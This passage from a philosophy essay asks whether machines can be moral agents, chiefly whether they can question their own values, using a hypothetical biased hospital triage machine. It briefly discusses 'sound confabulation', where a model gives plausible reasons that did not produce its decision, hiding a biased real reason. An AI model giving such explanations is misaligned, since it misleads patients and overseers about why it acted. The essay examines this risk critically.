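He also thinks that no set of rules could capture it. However carefully someone wrote down her moral views, applying the rules mechanically would sometimes strike her as wrong, even though she had not changed her mind. People still learn to behave well. A teacher shows a child what to do in a few cases and explains some of the reasons, and the child goes on to handle new ones. McDowell points out that even in arithmetic, past examples don't settle how a pupil will continue. In a case he borrows from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, a pupil who has learned to add 2 reaches 1000 and continues with 1004 and 1008.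 No finite list of the pupil's earlier answers could have ruled this out. According to McDowell, people continue in the same way because they share a human nature and a form of life, including a sense of which things are alike.

The kind person does not have to reason before acting, and McDowell finds the idea that virtuous acts must always result from reasoning "incredible in itself". She may not even weigh competing considerations. McDowell says that when courage requires facing danger, a courageous person does not see the danger as a reason to run at all, not even as one that better reasons outweigh. Someone who has to overcome the temptation to run shows self-control, which Aristotle distinguished from virtue.

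This suggests a serious challenge to step 2. A nurse who has to ask herself whether a patient's agony matters seems to understand the situation less well than one who simply goes to help. If so, the questioning that step 2 treats as a mark of sensitivity to value may sometimes indicate poor sensitivity.

But McDowell is describing a virtuous person, and most moral agents are not very virtuous. He also thinks that moral perception can be slow and take effort, and that one person can sometimes bring another to see a case differently by describing it well or explaining the point of a concept. He adds that selfish fantasy distorts people's view of what matters, so those who know this will not be confident that they have got things right. They already treat their present view as possibly mistaken, which is a large part of ethical inquiry. McDowell gives good grounds for thinking that right action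 need not come from inquiry, but he does not show that a being incapable of inquiry could have the sensitivity he describes.

### Whether machines could acquire this sensitivity

Graff (2024), in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, applies this tradition to machines, drawing on McDowell, David Wiggins, Stuart Hampshire and Martha Nussbaum. In Graff's summary, they agree that moral sensitivity is a practical skill, resembles perception and cannot be reduced to rules. Nussbaum, who compares it to playing jazz, argues that rules fall short because some morally relevant facts are unique. What a person owes a friend depends partly on their shared history, and a general rule cannot account for a history that no other friendship has.

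Graff concludes that, with foreseeable technology, machines can reliably do the right thing at most in restricted areas of life. Graff does not ask whether they can be moral agents.

Machines that follow rules are too rigid. Imagine a robot that reminds an elderly man to take his medicine. He refuses, and the robot must decide whether to alert his family. The right choice depends on whether he can still decide for himself, how overbearing his family is, and much else. Engineers might write a rule about families who show appropriate concern, but they would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which relatives express through their tone of voice, how often they visit and in many other ways.

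A machine that learns from examples can be more flexible, but it may learn the wrong lesson. Graff imagines that the same patient must avoid gluten but sometimes forgets, so the robot learns to intervene when he tries to buy bread. A person would understand that the aim is to prevent harm from gluten, while the robot may have learned only to react to anything shaped like bread. When gluten-free bread comes on the market, the robot stops him from buying that too. Image classifiers make comparable mistakes. Researchers have caused a network to label a panda as a gibbon by altering the picture in ways that people cannot see.

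Graff allows that a machine might in principle do the right thing as often as a good person does, but nobody could know this in advance. When we correct a person, we ask her to imagine being in someone else's position, and her answer and tone of voice give us some evidence that she has understood. Engineers who retrain a network get no such evidence. Graff describes training as giving a network labels such as "wrong" or a number for how wrong, which suits an image classifier better than a language model, since people can correct a language model in words. But a language model might output "I see your point" without having understood it. Semler agrees that existing systems lack the sensitivity a moral agent needs, but denies that the lack of a shared form of life makes it impossible in principle. Other philosophers go further than Graff and argue that no machine could make moral judgments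 if morality cannot be codified.

Graff's restricted areas are those where decisions should be impersonal and officials should not use their own discretion. It is doubtful that welfare fraud qualifies. Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of child benefit fraud, and some politicians and journalists blamed this partly on officials having too little freedom to judge individual cases. Graff's own example is disaster triage, where most countries already use checklists or decision trees to share out scarce medical resources.

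That is close to the hospital machine's job. Graff would still distrust the machine because it learned from examples instead of following rules, but rules written by the same staff would not have helped. Graff assumes that people broadly agree about what is right and sets aside disputes over the standards themselves. But people who share a form of life can also share its prejudices, and in the hospital everyone agreed on a standard that was wrong.

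### Doing right while believing it wrong

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson. Huck thinks helping Jim amounts to stealing from her. He decides to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting for runaway slaves, he cannot do it and lies to them instead.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, treats Huck's case as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. But sympathy is not always the better guide. In Bennett's example, a sick child screams when his mother tries to hand him to a doctor. If she followed her feelings, she would hold on to him, which might be wrong. So if Huck deserves credit, it cannot be simply because he followed his feelings.

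In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) asks when a right act earns its agent credit. She opens with Madame Bovary, who sews clothes for the poor and sends wood to women in childbirth. Flaubert, Arpaly says, does not admire her for it. Arpaly prefers to see Huck as a good boy with imperfect moral knowledge, rather than a bad boy who happens to do something good, as Bovary does. While travelling with Jim, Huck gradually comes to see him as a fellow human being, which is why he finds himself unable to hand Jim over. Jim's humanity also makes it right to help him, so Huck acts for the reason that makes his act right, although he would not describe it that way. The mother in Bennett's example would have no such reason for keeping her child from the doctor, because his fright does not make it right to do so.

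Some who doubt the inquiry requirement cannot accept this reading. McDowell discusses someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Concern for the friend would explain this equally well even if the person thought going to the party was right. McDowell thinks the act shows virtue only if the person's view of how to live also supports it, and Huck's view does not support helping Jim. Huck may not pass Semler's test either. Jim's humanity moves him, but he regards his reluctance to turn Jim in as a weakness, so it is doubtful that he counts Jim's humanity as a reason.

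It is also possible that Huck never really believes he is doing wrong. When he considers giving Jim up, much of his thinking is about what people at home would say and about going to hell. Perhaps he already has the right moral judgment and lacks only the words for it, in which case he does not act against his judgment.

The inquiry requirement concerns what an agent is capable of, so Huck's case is not a counterexample to it, even on Arpaly's reading. Huck does ask himself whether he is doing right. He judges his conduct by the rules he grew up with and never questions those rules, but nothing in the story suggests that he couldn't. His case does show that a person's reflections can lead him further from the truth than his sympathies do. A counterexample would have to be someone who responds to moral reasons as Huck does but is unable to question his values.

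### Acting for reasons without reflecting on them

Animals are the most likely candidates for beings that respond to moral reasons without being able to inquire into moral truth. The philosopher Mark Rowlands discusses an elephant named Grace, who tries to get a dying elephant back on her feet and is still beside her as night falls. He says that if Grace were human, we would not hesitate to describe her in moral terms.

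Rowlands (2012), in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, argues that some animals are moral subjects, which he defines as beings that are at least sometimes motivated to act by moral considerations. He accepts the usual view that animals are moral patients, beings that others can wrong, and not moral agents, but he thinks philosophers have overlooked this third category. Moral considerations motivate animals through emotions with moral content. If an elephant named Grace is distressed because another elephant is suffering, and she acts from that distress, then the suffering is her reason, whether or not she can think about it as a reason.

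Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Can Animals Be Moral?* reports that Rowlands holds that all moral agents are moral subjects, but only subjects who are responsible for their actions are moral agents. In IAI News' *Animal Morality*, he says he assumes, like most people today, that medieval courts were silly to try animals and execute those they found guilty.

One objection is that moral behaviour requires thinking of what one does in moral terms. Rowlands calls this view moral intellectualism and attributes it to the philosopher Tom Sorell, but Sorell denies holding it in *Sorell vs Rowlands*. He requires only that certain kinds of reason produce the behaviour. Rowlands accepts this requirement and thinks that some animals meet it, which Sorell doubts. They therefore disagree about what animals are like, and neither makes moral behaviour depend on reflection.

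Schrynemakers (2022), in *Animal Morality*, offers an alternative to Rowlands's account. On her view, animals select among their motives unconsciously. This gives them enough control for moral norms to apply to their actions, but they are not fully responsible because they are not aware of their reasons as reasons. In Semler's terms, such animals would have something like regulative control without fully recognising reasons as reasons.

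If Rowlands is right, animals can act for moral reasons without reflecting, which is a problem for step 2 if that step covers every being that acts for moral reasons. But Rowlands denies that these animals are responsible for their actions, because they lack sufficient understanding. They are therefore not moral agents in the full sense, so they are not counterexamples to the requirement itself. A defender of the requirement could argue that the understanding they lack includes the ability to ask whether their concerns are right.

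In *The Moral Agency of Animals*, Ring argues that Rowlands's moral subjects only respond to moral reasons and do not act for them, because acting for a reason involves being able to track it. She also thinks that he is wrong to deny responsibility to animals, and that he does so because he confuses moral agency with moral autonomy, an ideal that only some humans can aim at. If an animal can be responsible without being able to examine its own values, opponents of the inquiry requirement have their counterexample. But they would then have to accept that some animals are responsible for what they do, which many people will find harder to believe than the requirement.

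### Whether an unreflective sensitivity can correct itself

Those who think moral agency requires inquiry can accept that Huck acts well and that Grace is moved by another elephant's suffering. Their main reply is that an agent who never questions its moral sensitivity cannot find the errors in it. Huck was lucky that his sympathy conflicted with his principles. The hospital staff had no such conflict. The neglected patients' pain seemed less urgent to them, and the resulting ranking looked right. If one of them had checked the list by asking herself how each case felt, she would have been using the faulty sensitivity to test itself. The machine that learned from them has the same fault and cannot look for it. Semler also accepts that moral feelings and intuitions can mislead, and says that people scrutinise them through reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting intuitions and principles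 until they fit together.

Defenders of this view can answer that experience can correct perception without anybody asking a question. Suppose a nurse who discounts these patients' pain transfers to a ward where she looks after them every day. She never wonders whether she has been unfair, but after some weeks of hearing them at night and changing their dressings, she hurries to them as fast as she would to anyone else. McDowell's account of moral teaching supports this possibility. He says that instruction can alter and enrich a person's sensitivity to similarities between situations, and he does not think the learner has to guess at a principle.

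This is a plausible description of how many people's prejudices weaken, but whether the nurse improves depends on what she learns from. Suppose she starts by giving the patients' pain a weight of 0.5 when it should be 1, and each shift closes a fifth of the gap between her current weight and the one her experience suggests. If the patients' suffering affects her as it should, her experience suggests a weight of 1, and she reaches about 0.84 after five shifts and 0.95 after ten. If she takes her cue from colleagues who also give the pain a weight of 0.5, there is no gap to close, so she never changes. If the patients and her colleagues influence her equally, she levels off near 0.75, still unfair to the patients and unaware that she has stopped too soon.

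So experience can correct a sensitivity without inquiry if the experience is sound. The hospital machine has no such experience and can learn only from other people's judgments. The nurse has an advantage over it if people tend to respond to suffering when they see it up close. But she cannot tell when that tendency has failed her, whereas a colleague who asks why these patients wait longer can at least begin to find out.

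The reply from error shows that inquiry makes an agent more reliable. Step 2 is a stronger claim, based on the idea that regarding something as valuable means regarding it as something one could be wrong about. Whether the nurse meets that condition depends on how she views the change in herself. If she merely reacts differently now, like someone who has come to enjoy olives, she has not recognised an error. But if she is ashamed of how she used to treat these patients, she thinks her earlier response was mistaken, and she reached that conclusion without inquiring first.

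An adult who can think "I was wrong about them" seems normally able to wonder whether she is now wrong about someone else. Since step 2 requires only the ability to look for present mistakes, the nurse probably satisfies it. But someone could recognise past mistakes without being able to look for present ones. A small child may be sorry when he sees that he has hurt his sister, yet be quite unable to ask whether his present conduct is fair. He seems to have some sense of having been wrong, and it is hard to deny that his sister's pain matters to him as a value.

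The arguments therefore support a weaker version of step 2, which says that an agent sensitive to values as values must be able to regard its own responses as mistaken. They do not establish that it must also be able to look for the mistakes. The ability to look for them is easier to defend as a condition of responsibility. We don't blame the child for failing to examine his conduct, but we do blame the hospital staff, partly because they could have asked whether they were being fair. The hospital machine does not meet even the weaker requirement, because when engineers change its weights, it ranks patients differently without regarding the old ranking as wrong.

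## The case that behaviour or social role settles the matter

Some philosophers base moral agency on what a machine does, or on its role in people's dealings with each other. They think it makes no difference whether the machine could regard its old rankings as wrong.

To test their views, suppose the engineers discover the discount and retrain the hospital machine, which then gives every patient's pain full weight and ranks patients fairly for years. It still cannot inquire into whether its weights are right, and it would be applying the discount today if the engineers had missed it.

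### Choosing a level of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that whether something is an agent depends on how one describes it. A description includes some features and leaves out the rest, and they call the chosen set a level of abstraction. A collector, a mechanic and an economist can all describe the same car correctly, the collector by its past owners and anti-theft device, the mechanic by its engine and paintwork, and the economist by its running costs.

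At a very coarse level, an agent is anything that produces an effect. Earthquakes would then be agents, so Floridi and Sanders choose a finer level with three criteria:

- Interactivity: the agent and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the agent can change its state without responding directly to something outside it.
- Adaptability: the agent's experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

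They illustrate adaptability with Menace, a device that the researcher Donald Michie made from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 boxes represents a position on the board, and the coloured beads inside represent possible moves. An operator chooses each move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. The operator removes the drawn beads after a loss and replaces each with four of the same colour after a win. If a box holds two beads for each of three moves, each move has a probability of 1/3. The chosen move's probability falls to 1/5 after a loss and rises to 5/9 after a win.

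Someone who watches a single game cannot see Menace adapt. Someone who watches many games sees it improve, so at that level it is an agent. But someone who looks inside the boxes sees only a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, and at that level Menace is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

Floridi and Sanders add that an action is moral if it can cause moral good or evil, and that an agent is moral if it can perform such actions. They imagine a security camera trained on two agents, H and W, which monitor patients and learn from past treatments. H kills a patient and W cures one. One agent is human and the other is a machine, but an observer who looks only at the three criteria cannot tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents.

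This kind of moral agency requires no mental states, free will or responsibility. A machine can be accountable, in the sense that it is the source of something evil and people may reprogram it as a result, without deserving blame. Floridi and Sanders also count some animals and organisations as moral agents, whereas Rowlands excludes animals because they are not responsible for what they do.

### Applying the criteria to the hospital machine

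The hospital machine is interactive. New patient records change its list, and the list changes who gets a bed.

The machine's autonomy depends on what the observer records. Suppose it re-sorts the list at midnight because patients have been waiting longer. Someone who records only the patients' details and the list sees the list change without new input, so the machine is autonomous at that level. Someone who also records the hospital clock sees the machine responding to the clock.

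The machine is not adaptable if the engineers fix its weights after training. If they instead let it keep learning from the staff's decisions, an observer who followed its rankings for a year would see its rule change. But as with Menace, the machine would not count as adaptable to an observer who could read the code and see that the learning procedure itself is fixed.

By the three criteria, the corrected machine with fixed weights is not an agent, but a version that keeps learning from prejudiced staff is a moral agent, because it adapts and its rankings can help or harm patients. Adaptability is the closest of the three to ethical inquiry, but it requires only that experience can change the machine's rules, even if the change is for the worse and the machine has not questioned anything.

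Floridi and Sanders also call an agent good if all its actions respect a threshold on the features that the observer records, and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the threshold allows two patients who differ only in their group to differ by at most 1 point in priority. The original machine violates this threshold because it gave four fewer points to a patient whose pain was 8 if she belonged to the neglected group. A corrected machine that kept learning, and so counted as an agent, would be good as long as it treated the groups alike.

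But someone has to choose the threshold. Before anyone noticed the discount, the staff might have required the machine to stay within one point of their own scores. The original machine would have passed, but the corrected one would have failed because it gave that patient four points more than the staff did. Floridi and Sanders can therefore call a machine good relative to a threshold even if it cannot question its standards, but their criteria don't determine whether the threshold is right.

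Grodzinsky and colleagues (2008) object to the choice of level of abstraction. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, they distinguish the user's view of a machine from the designer's and imagine a machine controlled by a table of instructions. If the machine cannot modify its table, a designer can tell it apart from a human being. They conclude that such a machine is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

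Floridi and Sanders think some levels are better than others, since people can compare how informative or coherent the resulting descriptions are. The right level for moral agency must also include adult human beings. That still leaves many levels, including one at which observers record whether an agent ever questions its own standards. Human beings would qualify at that level too, but the hospital machine would not. Floridi and Sanders record few features because a simpler description also covers organisations and groups whose members cause harm together. That is a good reason if one wants to study where harm comes from, but it doesn't show that questioning one's standards is irrelevant to moral agency.

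### Wallach and Allen's two scales

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen describe moral capacities in machines as a matter of degree. They use two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations. An aircraft's autopilot has a good deal of autonomy but little moral sensitivity. MedEthEx, a program that applies principles of medical ethics to cases, has more moral sensitivity but little autonomy, since it leaves the decision to people.

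Wallach and Allen say that machines low on both scales have operational morality, which means that designers and users entirely control any values in the machines' behaviour. Full moral agents are high on both scales. Machines between these extremes have functional morality, which means that they can themselves assess and respond to some moral challenges.

The corrected hospital machine probably has a limited functional morality, because it responds to pain and urgency in cases the engineers never saw. It has little autonomy if a clerk reviews every ranking, and much more if the hospital lets it assign beds automatically. The two scales show why the hospital should not give the machine more autonomy merely because it is fast or cheap.

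Neither scale directly measures the ability to question one's standards. Engineers could make a machine more sensitive by having it respond to more of the facts they consider relevant, but it might still be unable to question which facts they chose. Wallach and Allen do not claim that functional morality amounts to full moral agency, however, so a defender of the inquiry requirement can accept their scales and add that a full moral agent must be able to inquire.

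### Brophy's ten criteria for language models

The hospital machine only ranks patients. A language model in its place could also explain its rankings and respond to complaints, which gives observers much more behaviour to judge. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, proposes ten criteria for judging it.

| Criterion | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Act in line with widely accepted moral principles |
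| Context sensitivity | Pick out the morally relevant details of a situation and adjust to them |
| Normative integrity | Keep to a defined set of values and resist biases in its training data |
| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledge reasonable moral disagreement and the limits of its own knowledge |
| Systemic resilience | Keep behaving well under attack, stress or unexpected input |
| Trustworthiness | Perform well enough on the other criteria to justify people's reliance on it |
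| Corrigibility | Change reliably when people correct or retrain it |
| Partial transparency | Give useful explanations, even if they don't reveal the underlying computation |
| Functional autonomy | Carry out morally significant tasks without constant supervision |
| Moral imagination | Respond well to new dilemmas, go beyond biases in its training data and ideally criticise bad norms |

Brophy assumes that language models are not moral agents and offers the criteria to help people decide whether to use these models for morally significant work. Critics may call such a system's behaviour moral fakery. Brophy accepts the comparison with an actor playing a virtuous person, provided the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. He adds that people, too, often make up reasons for their moral judgments afterwards.

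He therefore accepts what he calls "sound confabulation", in which a system gives good reasons for a decision even though those reasons may not have produced it. This could be dangerous in the hospital. If the model ranked a patient low because of her group but cited her short waiting time, the explanation might be reasonable enough to keep anyone from finding the real reason.

### Whether the criteria bring inquiry back

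Metaethical awareness and moral imagination come closest to ethical inquiry. To test for metaethical awareness, Brophy suggests asking a system morally ambiguous questions and checking whether it acknowledges uncertainty or a range of views. A model could pass by learning which topics people argue about. Nobody at the hospital argued about the discount, so such a model would express confidence about it when it should have had doubts. A careful inquirer may fail the test because she reaches a firm conclusion on a question that divides other people.

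Moral imagination is more demanding. Brophy considers a model trained on texts from before the American Civil War. Such a model might condemn Huckleberry Finn for helping Jim escape. Brophy would like it to approve of Huck's act, even though its training data support condemning it.

A single success would prove little, since the engineers might have told the model that slavery is wrong. But if a model repeatedly found faults in accepted norms that its engineers had never noticed, and gave good reasons, it would be doing much of what people do when they inquire into ethics. This would be hard to explain without supposing that the model could examine norms. In this sense moral imagination brings back the inquiry requirement in behavioural form, though Brophy makes it only an ideal for useful systems, not a condition of moral agency.

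Moral imagination is also hard to judge, because assessors have to recognise good criticism. Readers today know that slavery was wrong, but assessors in Huck's home town would have marked the model down for approving of what he did. The hospital staff might have treated an objection to their discount as an error and retrained the model to stop making it. The model would then have shown corrigibility, but it would have lost the criticism that showed moral imagination.

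This conflict is less serious if the model can state its objection and leave the decision to people, as a junior doctor might. Brophy also allows any output within the range of ethically defensible human responses. But people still have to decide which responses are defensible, and the ten criteria provide no independent way to correct their mistakes.

### Whether "moral agent" has changed its meaning

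The main objection to basing moral agency on behaviour is Semler's, that doing so changes the concept. Floridi and Sanders do not require a moral agent to act for moral reasons or to be responsible, so they and their critics may mean different things by "moral agency".

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, contrast this view with what they call the standard view. Deborah Johnson, one of its main defenders, holds that an agent's own beliefs, desires and other mental states must cause what it does. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* gives different conditions, including making free choices, deliberating about what one ought to do, and applying moral rules correctly in clear cases. The deliberation condition is close to the inquiry requirement, but someone could deliberate about how to apply a rule without questioning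 the rule itself.

One could keep most of what is useful in the behavioural accounts without using the word "agent". Brey (2014) uses the term "moral factors" for the parts of a network, including technological artefacts, that have moral implications. The hospital machine is clearly a moral factor. Behdadi and Munthe see an advantage in calling it an agent, because Floridi and Sanders can then treat serious harm by an advanced machine as more than bad luck or a technical fault. But we can still investigate the machine's part in the harm if we call it a moral factor, so this advantage seems small.

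Defenders of behavioural accounts reply that nobody can check whether the traditional criteria are met. Floridi and Sanders argue that requiring mental states presupposes access to other minds that people cannot count on having. Patients have to infer a nurse's compassion from what she says and does. Her colleagues still treat her as a moral agent, so it seems unfair to demand more evidence from a machine.

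This reply shows that people need to rely on behaviour as evidence, not that moral agency consists of behaviour. Courts infer a defendant's intentions from his conduct, yet two people can do the same thing when only one intends the result. Behdadi and Munthe make a related point using Linda Johansson's "as if" approach, which holds that people should treat anything that shows the usual outward signs of the relevant mental states as if it had them. People could then go on judging by behaviour without changing what "moral agent" means.

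The same behaviour can also be better evidence in one case than in another. When a nurse says she is unsure whether a ranking is fair, she is usually unsure. A language model may produce the same sentence because its training rewarded such sentences, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to doubt.

The ability to question standards is sometimes easier to check in a machine than in a person. Engineers who know how the hospital machine works can see that nothing in it evaluates its weights. A large language model is much harder to inspect, so the reply is stronger in that case.

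### Taking part in the practice of holding responsible

Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers should stop asking what makes something a moral agent, partly because they use the term in so many ways that some of their disagreements may not be real. They propose asking instead how far artificial entities should take part in practices that normally involve moral agents, such as holding one another responsible. People could answer that question without using the term "moral agent".

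Suppose a patient dies because the hospital machine, after years of learning from new decisions, ranked her too low. The staff followed the list in good faith, and nobody, including the engineers, could have predicted the error. If the machine is not responsible either, it may seem that nobody is. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Behdadi and Munthe discuss proposals for dealing with such gaps, in which the designers, users and investors might agree to share responsibility or a government might assign it to them.

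These arrangements need a moral justification, because a society can hold the wrong things responsible. Medieval courts tried animals, and if people's practices settled who is a moral agent, those animals would have been moral agents for as long as the trials continued. Behdadi and Munthe avoid this result by asking which practices people ought to have. However, that question is hard to answer without considering what the participants can do. Trying a pig is unjust partly because the pig cannot understand the charge. Behdadi and Munthe accept that the capacities in the traditional accounts can be reasons for or against including something in a practice.

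They also warn of a demarcation problem. Any rule that excludes machines may also exclude some people who ought to be included. If the hospital held responsible only those who could question their own standards, it might exclude some adults with severe intellectual disabilities. A defender of the inquiry requirement could reply that people already excuse some adults from blame and still owe them full respect.

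On this approach, the corrected machine's inability to question its standards is a reason to limit its role. The hospital might let it rank patients every day but have people hear any complaint that the ranking system itself is unfair. The hospital could decide this without settling whether the machine is a moral agent.

Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, aims to connect accounts based on capacities with those based on practice. His thesis includes an unpublished manuscript on the "co-construction" of moral agency, a word that suggests agents develop it together. Raising a child is one example of how this could work. Parents ask a small boy why he hit his sister before he can answer properly, and their questions help him learn how. As his answers improve, they hold him more responsible.

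The corrected machine cannot develop in this way through complaints while its weights are fixed, because the engineers have to deal with every complaint themselves. They could build a machine that learned directly from complaints, and it would have a larger part in the practice. But if it learned only to predict which rankings people would complain about, it would be no better able to ask whether the complaints were justified.

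## The case that machines cannot inquire into ethics

If moral agency requires the ability to inquire into ethics, showing that no machine can do so would rule out moral agency in machines. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue only that current AI systems work within objectives that people programmed and lack the critical self-reflection that full autonomy requires. They do not rule out future systems that have it. Other philosophers go further and hold that something about ethics, feeling or computation prevents any machine from inquiring into ethics.

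We can assess their arguments by considering a machine that at least seems to inquire. Suppose the hospital's engineers add an auditor, a language model that can read the rankings, the patients' records and a good deal of moral philosophy. Nobody tells it about the discounted pain. It writes a memo pointing out that one group of patients waits longer than others in equal pain, and it considers and rejects several possible justifications. When a doctor criticises one of its arguments, the auditor withdraws that argument and offers a better one. Anyone who thinks that machines cannot inquire needs to explain why the auditor isn't inquiring.

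### The life behind a moral opinion

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) describes Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If treatment continues, his father will probably live for another ten years in worse health. Adam consults a phone app that learned from ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks Adam is foolish and shallow. Yet nobody would say that of a man who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments or follows a good mechanic's advice about his car.

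Sparrow, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, explains the difference by saying that ethics is personal. If the mechanic is wrong, the car's owner can console himself that he took the best advice available, but any remorse Adam feels will be about his own decision. Moral opinions also get some of their force from the people who hold them. Sparrow remarks that a sentiment can be profound when a moral exemplar expresses it and banal when printed on a tea towel. We listen to someone who has faced a similar choice and knows how serious it is, but may learn nothing from a glib person who uses the same words.

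His case against moral machines then has four steps.

1. A speaker has moral authority only if she can stand behind her words, which depends on the life she has led and the seriousness that her face, voice and conduct express.
2. A being makes moral decisions of its own only if it could intelligibly feel remorse for them.
3. Machines do not lead lives of this kind, and they lack faces and bodies expressive enough for people to tell real remorse from an imitation.
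4. So machines can neither speak about ethics with authority nor make moral decisions of their own.

Sparrow holds that ethics is not a matter of opinion and that a person cannot make her decision correct just by approving of it. It is therefore surprising that the force of a moral claim should depend on who makes it. Unsigned writing is a good test of whether it does.

Suppose someone pins an anonymous note to the ward's noticeboard, in which she writes that these patients wait longer than others in equal pain and asks what could justify it. The staff know nothing about her life and cannot see her face, but they can still check the records, look for a justification and fail to find one. Sparrow can partly accommodate this case, because he accepts that theoretical advice, such as an explanation of expected utility, is worth the same whoever gives it. He adds that such advice is often "motivationally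 inert". The note might leave the staff unmoved when a colleague's account of her nights with these patients would have shaken them. But that difference is in how the two affect people, and the note could be right even if everybody ignored it.

If the staff then discovered that a program had produced the note by joining sentences at random, they would stop crediting its author with insight, but the patients would still be waiting longer and the staff would still owe them an answer. The worth of an argument therefore does not depend on its source, and a good argument does not prove that its source inquired. Sparrow compares moral advice from a machine to advice from a book. The comparison suits the random program better than the auditor, which can reply to an objection that nobody has raised before.

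Moral authority is different from the ability to inquire. A student nurse on her first day may be the only person who asks why these patients wait longer. Her colleagues have little reason to defer to her, but she has started to inquire. Step 1 therefore bears on how much weight the staff should give the auditor's conclusions, but it doesn't show that the auditor reached them without inquiring.

Step 2 concerns decisions, but people often inquire into moral questions that are not theirs to decide. A historian can ask whether a general was right to burn a city, even though the historian has no prospect of feeling remorse for it. The auditor could similarly ask what the hospital staff should do. If Sparrow is right about remorse, the auditor might be able to inquire into ethics and still not be a moral agent, because blaming it would have little point.

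The third step is the weakest. Sparrow argues that people could never tell from a machine's output whether its words match its internal state. He infers that because people cannot tell a wise machine from a foolish one, neither word applies to machines. But doctors once could not tell which unresponsive patients were conscious, even though some were. Sparrow would answer that the patients had human lives and human faces, so they already had a place among people. He grants that a machine might come to have such a place too, but suspects that it would then be unclear whether it was a machine at all. If so, his conclusion partly reflects what he is willing to call a machine.

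### Rules and learning from examples

In a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser give another argument that machines cannot make moral judgments. They claim that moral judgment cannot be codified, or reduced to an exhaustive list of principles, and that machines only follow instructions that people have specified. Danaher (2015) reconstructs the argument premise by premise in *Should we stop killer robots*.

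The argument applies even to machines that are more reliable than people. Purves and his colleagues accept that an autonomous weapon might identify targets better and react faster than a soldier. Danaher illustrates the point with a soldier who has sound moral judgment but hits the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine that does so only 5 per cent of the time. Purves and his colleagues would still say that the machine was not acting for the right reasons. They intend their conclusion to hold "for future iterations of AI into perpetuity".

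They argue mainly that morality cannot be codified, citing McDowell and the particularist Jonathan Dancy. They also mention philosophers who accept moral principles but think applying them takes judgment. They treat the premise about machines as fairly obvious, and support it by citing Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, who argued that a discrete list of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions.

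Machines that learn from examples put this premise in doubt. The engineers who built the hospital's ranking machine wrote instructions for adjusting its weights until its rankings matched the staff's, but nobody wrote instructions for trading pain against waiting time. Danaher likewise replies that in machine learning the programmer supplies rules of statistical induction, which the machine uses to form its own principles. The machine does follow rules at every step, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers. A nurse's brain cells also obey the laws of chemistry, but we don't infer that she makes ethical judgments by applying those laws.

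A good reply to this is that the weights are fixed once training ends, and they then produce a verdict on any case the engineers enter. The finished machine is therefore a kind of code. If no code captures morality, the machine must get some cases wrong.

Whether that follows depends on what "codified" means. Suppose a case consists of 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient. A table with the right verdict for each of the 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) possible cases would be a complete code for them. A particularist could accept that such a table exists, but would deny that anyone could condense it into principles. She would also deny that 20 facts chosen in advance would include everything that might matter. A learning machine does not need condensed principles. The second denial does count against the ranking machine, which cannot consider a fact if its engineers provided no input for it.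 It counts much less against the auditor, which can take in whatever people can describe in words.

The human brain seems to be a finite mechanism, and people make sound moral judgments, which counts against the stronger claim that no finite mechanism could make them. Danaher mentions the possibility of copying a brain's workings in silicon, which would reproduce whatever the brain does without anyone having to state a moral principle. Purves and his colleagues concede the bare possibility that a machine could emulate human moral judgment, but they doubt that a robot could replicate consciousness, which some philosophers think judgment requires. That argument no longer depends on whether morality can be codified. Semler points out that if codifiability is the problem, it is a problem about how people program machines, and a machine without consciousness need not follow a moral rulebook.

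Philosophers have also tried to describe machines that make the right kind of judgment without following a moral code. According to KU News' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, one recent paper treats transformer models, the networks behind today's language models, as a functional equivalent of practical judgment that can form maxims that take morally relevant facts into account. Another proposal, the Moral Decision Machine, relies on people's judgments.

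A machine can work without a moral code and still not inquire into ethics, as the ranking machine does. But the codifiability argument gives no reason to think that the auditor cannot inquire.

### Machines without feelings

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) applies the idea to ethics. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep promises and betray friends as people do, but without any guilt, sympathy or pleasure. Véliz thinks that existing algorithms are like moral zombies in the limited range of tasks they perform, and that neither can be a moral agent because neither is sentient, which for her means able to feel pleasure and pain. She rejects Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents because she thinks nothing could identify ethical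 problems and respond to them properly without being sentient.

Some of Véliz's examples are about goals. Algorithms have helped American for-profit colleges find customers by looking for people in the poorest postal codes who clicked on advertisements for payday loans. Those algorithms did not question whether it was right to prey on vulnerable people, and they could not have left for a more ethical line of work. Similarly, a killer robot cannot reflect on what it has done and become a pacifist. Véliz is surely right that such systems fail to inquire, but their design explains the failure, whether or not they feel anything. A moral zombie behaves exactly as people do, so it would sometimes express moral doubts about its job and resign.

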